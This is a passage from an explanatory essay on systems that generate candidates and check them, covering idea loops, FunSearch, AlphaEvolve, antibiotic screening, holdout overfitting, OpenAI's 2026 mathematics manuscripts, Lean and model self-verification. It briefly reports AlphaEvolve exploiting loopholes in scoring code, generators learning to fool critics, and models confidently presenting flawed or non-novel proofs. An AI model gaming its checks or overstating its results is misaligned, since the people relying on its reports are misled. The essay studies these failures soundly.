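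Random rewards can still produce a good model by luck, as they did in the run that reached 80.0%. Nothing in the coin tosses distinguished that run from the fifteen others trained on the same answers, so Mao and colleagues could identify it only by testing all sixteen models on held-out problems with known answers.

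## Systems that generate candidates and check them

Some systems use testing to pick out a few good results, as Mao and colleagues did with their sixteen models. One part of the system proposes candidates, most of which may be wrong, and a checker accepts or rejects each one.

### The daydreaming loop

In 2025, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed such a system for ideas in *LLM Daydreaming*. A program draws two pieces of text at random from a store of facts, and a language model looks for a non-obvious connection between them, such as an analogy or a shared problem. A model prompted to act as a critic then scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where later draws can combine them with other facts.

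Gwern was trying to explain why models that know so much had made no major discovery, which is no longer true in mathematics. He points to two ways models differ from human researchers. Their weights stay fixed after training, and they work only when given a task, whereas people have ideas while their minds wander. Gwern presents the loop as a guess about how the brain produces such ideas.

The pairs are random because the most valuable connections may be ones nobody would think to look for. The supply of pairs is also hard to exhaust. A store of 10,000 facts contains about 50 million pairs, and each new idea adds another 10,000. If one pair in 10,000 leads to a real connection, each new idea will lead on average to one more.

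The design rests on the assumption that ideas are easier to judge than to produce, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to invent one. The search is expensive because almost all combinations are useless. Gwern roughly estimates, based on human thought rather than measurements, that daydreaming could multiply costs by up to 20, though the essay also mentions a factor of 100. Few users would pay this for an occasional insight, so Gwern expects developers to run such loops mainly to produce training data for cheaper models.

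The software engineer Sean Goedecke had already been building a similar system, which he describes in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*. The models he tried mostly proposed vague links between facts, such as touch screens that use "the networked nature of mycelium". The results improved when he restricted the facts to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem. A model asked repeatedly for a random fact kept returning to a small set, so he had to request lists of twenty facts, one discipline at a time.

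Goedecke often couldn't tell whether an idea was good until he chose a problem he knew well. The system then produced a few ideas that seemed new and promising to him. He doesn't say how many it generated in total, so the hit rate is unknown.

### The arithmetic of rare hits

Suppose one idea in 10,000 is true, and a checker accepts 90% of true ideas and 1% of false ones. Out of a million ideas, 100 are true, and the checker accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 9,999 of the 999,900 false ones, so less than 1% of the ideas it accepts are true.

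A further check multiplies the odds that an accepted idea is real by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, provided that its errors are independent of the earlier ones:

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ checks} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{k},$$

where a is the share of real ideas that each check accepts and b is the share of false ones. Here a/b is 90.

| Checks | Real ideas accepted | False ideas accepted | Share that is real |
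|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three, independent | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, the second repeating every decision of the first | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, the second repeating a tenth of the first one's mistakes | 81 | 1,090 | 7% |

Two checks are independent in this sense if a false idea that passed one is no more likely than other false ideas to pass the other. In the last row, the second checker repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes and judges everything else independently, and the share of ideas passing both checks that are real falls from 45% to 7%. Two prompts to the same model probably overlap by more than a tenth, since the same association can produce both answers.

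The second check examines only about 1% of the ideas, so it can use 99 times as many resources per idea as the first without using more in total. This is a reason to run the checks that need the fewest resources first.

Storing the ideas that pass the critic can compound its errors. If 45% of the stored ideas are real, only about 20% of randomly drawn pairs contain two real ideas. If the loop also trains its generator on the critic's scores, the generator can learn to produce whatever the critic wrongly accepts, which is the same problem as with the checker that accepted every answer beginning with "Certainly". Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether ideas should go to an outside judge before the loop saves them.

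### Kinds of checker

Checkers differ in what their acceptance shows, as well as in how often they make mistakes.

| Checker | What acceptance shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what its author intended, and whether it is new |
| Program tests | The program gave the required results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and loopholes in the tests |
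| Held-out data | The link recurs in other data from the same source | Other sources, and the effect of using the same data repeatedly |
| Physical experiment | The effect occurred under the conditions of the experiment | Other conditions, such as those inside a patient |
| Another model's judgement | The candidate fits what that model has learned | Mistakes that both models make |

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, used an exact check. One of its tasks was to find large cap sets. A cap set of dimension 8 is a collection of eight-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three strings have, in every position, either the same digit or three different ones. There are more than 10^700 ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 possible strings. Checking one choice is easy, because any two strings have exactly one third string that would complete a forbidden trio. For each of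 the 130,816 pairs, the computer only has to check whether that third string is in the collection.

FunSearch's language model wrote short functions that ranked the strings, rather than writing out cap sets directly. A fixed program then added strings in that order, skipping any that would complete a forbidden trio, so the results could not include a false cap set even if nearly every function was bad. Each function's score was the size of the resulting set, and high-scoring functions went into later prompts as examples to improve on. After runs of around a million functions, the system had found a cap set of 512 strings, while the largest known before had 496.

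AlphaEvolve, a successor announced by Google DeepMind in May 2025, modifies whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Strassen's 1969 algorithm. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers. Google could not verify this rule with a proof, so it tested the rule in simulations, including on recent workloads kept out of the search, and then in actual use. Google reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide.

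A search can also find loopholes in its tests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, tried on 67 problems, sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring code, for example when the code tested a condition only at selected points. Random tests have a similar weakness even when no search exploits it. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 will pass a hundred random tests about 90% of the time.

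### A test on bacteria

In the empirical sciences, the final check is often an experiment. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 molecules, about 5% of which had stopped *E. coli* bacteria from growing. The network then ranked about 6,000 other molecules, most of them drugs or former drug candidates. The researchers tested 99 of the highest-ranked molecules and the 63 lowest-ranked. Growth stopped with 51 of the high-ranked molecules and only two of the low-ranked ones.

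Testing the low-ranked molecules showed how many hits the network had missed among them. Most generate-and-check systems discard rejected candidates without rechecking them, so nobody knows how many good ones they lose. One of the successful molecules, which the researchers named halicin, also cleared infections in mice, which tests on bacteria in a dish could not have shown. Mouse tests still cannot establish that a drug is safe for people.

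Five years later, in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan and colleagues used models to design new molecules instead of ranking existing ones. They made 24 of the designs in the laboratory. Seven had selective antibacterial activity, and the two best reduced infections in mice. The models had proposed more than 36 million compounds, so software did nearly all the filtering. The experiments measured the quality only of compounds the software had kept.

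### How held-out data wears out

Testing one model on held-out data is a fair check, but a system that uses the result to choose its next candidate gradually fits the held-out data too. Suppose that 10,000 held-out examples have labels decided by coin toss, and a program creates 2,000 models that guess at random. About half of them will score slightly above 50% by luck. If the program keeps those and takes their majority vote on each example, the vote will be right about 60% of the time on the held-out set, but still only 50% of the time on new data. This is the multiple comparisons problem again, made worse because the program combines the lucky results.

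Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *The reusable holdout*. They created data with 10,000 variables, none related to the labels, and built a classifier from 500 variables that looked predictive in both the training set and the held-out set. The classifier was more than 60% accurate on the held-out set but 50% accurate on fresh data.

Their remedy puts a program between the developer and the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the answers from the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ, it reports the held-out answer with a little random noise added. With this program, the reported accuracy in the same experiment stayed near 50%. The protection is limited because each large difference reveals something about the held-out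 set, and after enough of them the developer needs new data.

People seem to overfit held-out data more slowly than this experiment suggests. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred public competitions in which entrants could repeatedly submit models for scoring on the same data, and found little sign of serious overfitting. An automated loop may overfit more, since it can make far more submissions and uses every score to decide what to try next.

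### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Formal proof checking has a rate of false acceptance so close to zero that nearly every proof it accepts is valid, even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal model, each with a Lean proof that OpenAI's staff helped prepare.

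The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 form 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

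OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that this group of papers had no Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, correcting proofs, claims and hypotheses. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

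Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. These are individual experts' first impressions, not a systematic audit.

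Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. For results without Lean proofs, the share of problems the model solves affects how many of the accepted solutions are wrong. Suppose that OpenAI's other checks accept 90% of the correct solutions and 1% of the wrong ones, like the checker in the table. If the model solves one problem in ten, about 9% of the accepted solutions will be wrong. If it solves one in a hundred, about 52% will be. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true rates. They can't be calculated from the 372 groups because OpenAI selected the results it considered significant, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out.

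### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

Lean checks a formal statement, which may not match what a mathematician meant. For natural numbers, for instance, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula with a minus sign can be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. To find such differences, a person has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not every step of the proof.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, which verifies the theorem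 but leaves the error in the written proof.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and its Lean code. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four more derivatives of a function than it bounds, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five. Lean had therefore certified a weaker estimate, using a different calculation.

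Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The difference matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results, because Lean has not checked those results as the paper states them.

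The same article proves that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. Mathematicians can still compare an individual paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

Lean can verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new, so novelty needs a separate check. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The man who maintains the list replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

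### Can a model check its own work?

Each of these systems uses a checker outside the model that generates the candidates. A trained model may not need one if it can already recognise its own mistakes. The argument for this is strongest where checking an answer takes less work than finding it. To factorise 8,633, a person may have to try 23 prime numbers before reaching 89, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Checking a person's birthday is no easier than recalling it, because both require the same knowledge.

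Researchers measure this as the gap between generating and verifying. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and then accepts a share a of its right answers and b of its wrong ones, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)} - p.$$

If a model is right 60% of the time, and its check accepts 90% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, then 73% of the accepted answers are right, 13 points higher than without the check. If the check accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, then however confident the model sounds, checking does not improve accuracy.

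Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review and revise its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it generates them depends on the task and the model. A version of the gap grew steadily with pretraining computation on mathematics. There was almost no gap on factual questions, as one would expect if a model has to use the same stored association to answer and to check.

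Later in 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang showed how much a model could gain from checking its own work. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write solutions to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, list the errors in them, and revise. Their program accepted a solution only after it had passed five of the model's checks in a row. It solved five of the six problems, whereas the same model had earned 31.6% of the points in an independent test that chose the best of 32 attempts. Requiring five passes filters out lapses that occur in only some readings, but because the checks are not independent, it cannot filter out a mistake that the model makes every time.

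Developers can also train a model to do the checking. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that its proof-writing model tended to label its own proofs correct even when a separately trained verifier could identify the flaws. DeepSeek then rewarded the writing model for accurate self-assessments as well as good proofs, and the resulting system solved five of the six Olympiad problems. The final model could check its own proofs, but this ability came partly from mathematicians, who had scored the proofs on which DeepSeek first trained the verifier.

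Research-level problems remained harder to judge. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' trials, models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. If the models accepted every proof they wrote, their gap was zero. OpenAI submitted attempts from a newer model and, after hearing from experts, thought at least six were probably right. Other mathematicians soon found possible flaws in at least one of the six.

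Using a different model as the checker helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, a mathematics professor says that every model they asked made the same subtle error, so a panel of those models would have approved it unanimously.

By October 2026, a model could at least find some faults that its developer had overlooked. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the Navier–Stokes estimate with its Lean version, it found the extra derivative and the lines of code responsible in less than four minutes. They had told the model which estimate they suspected, so it might not have found the difference on its own.
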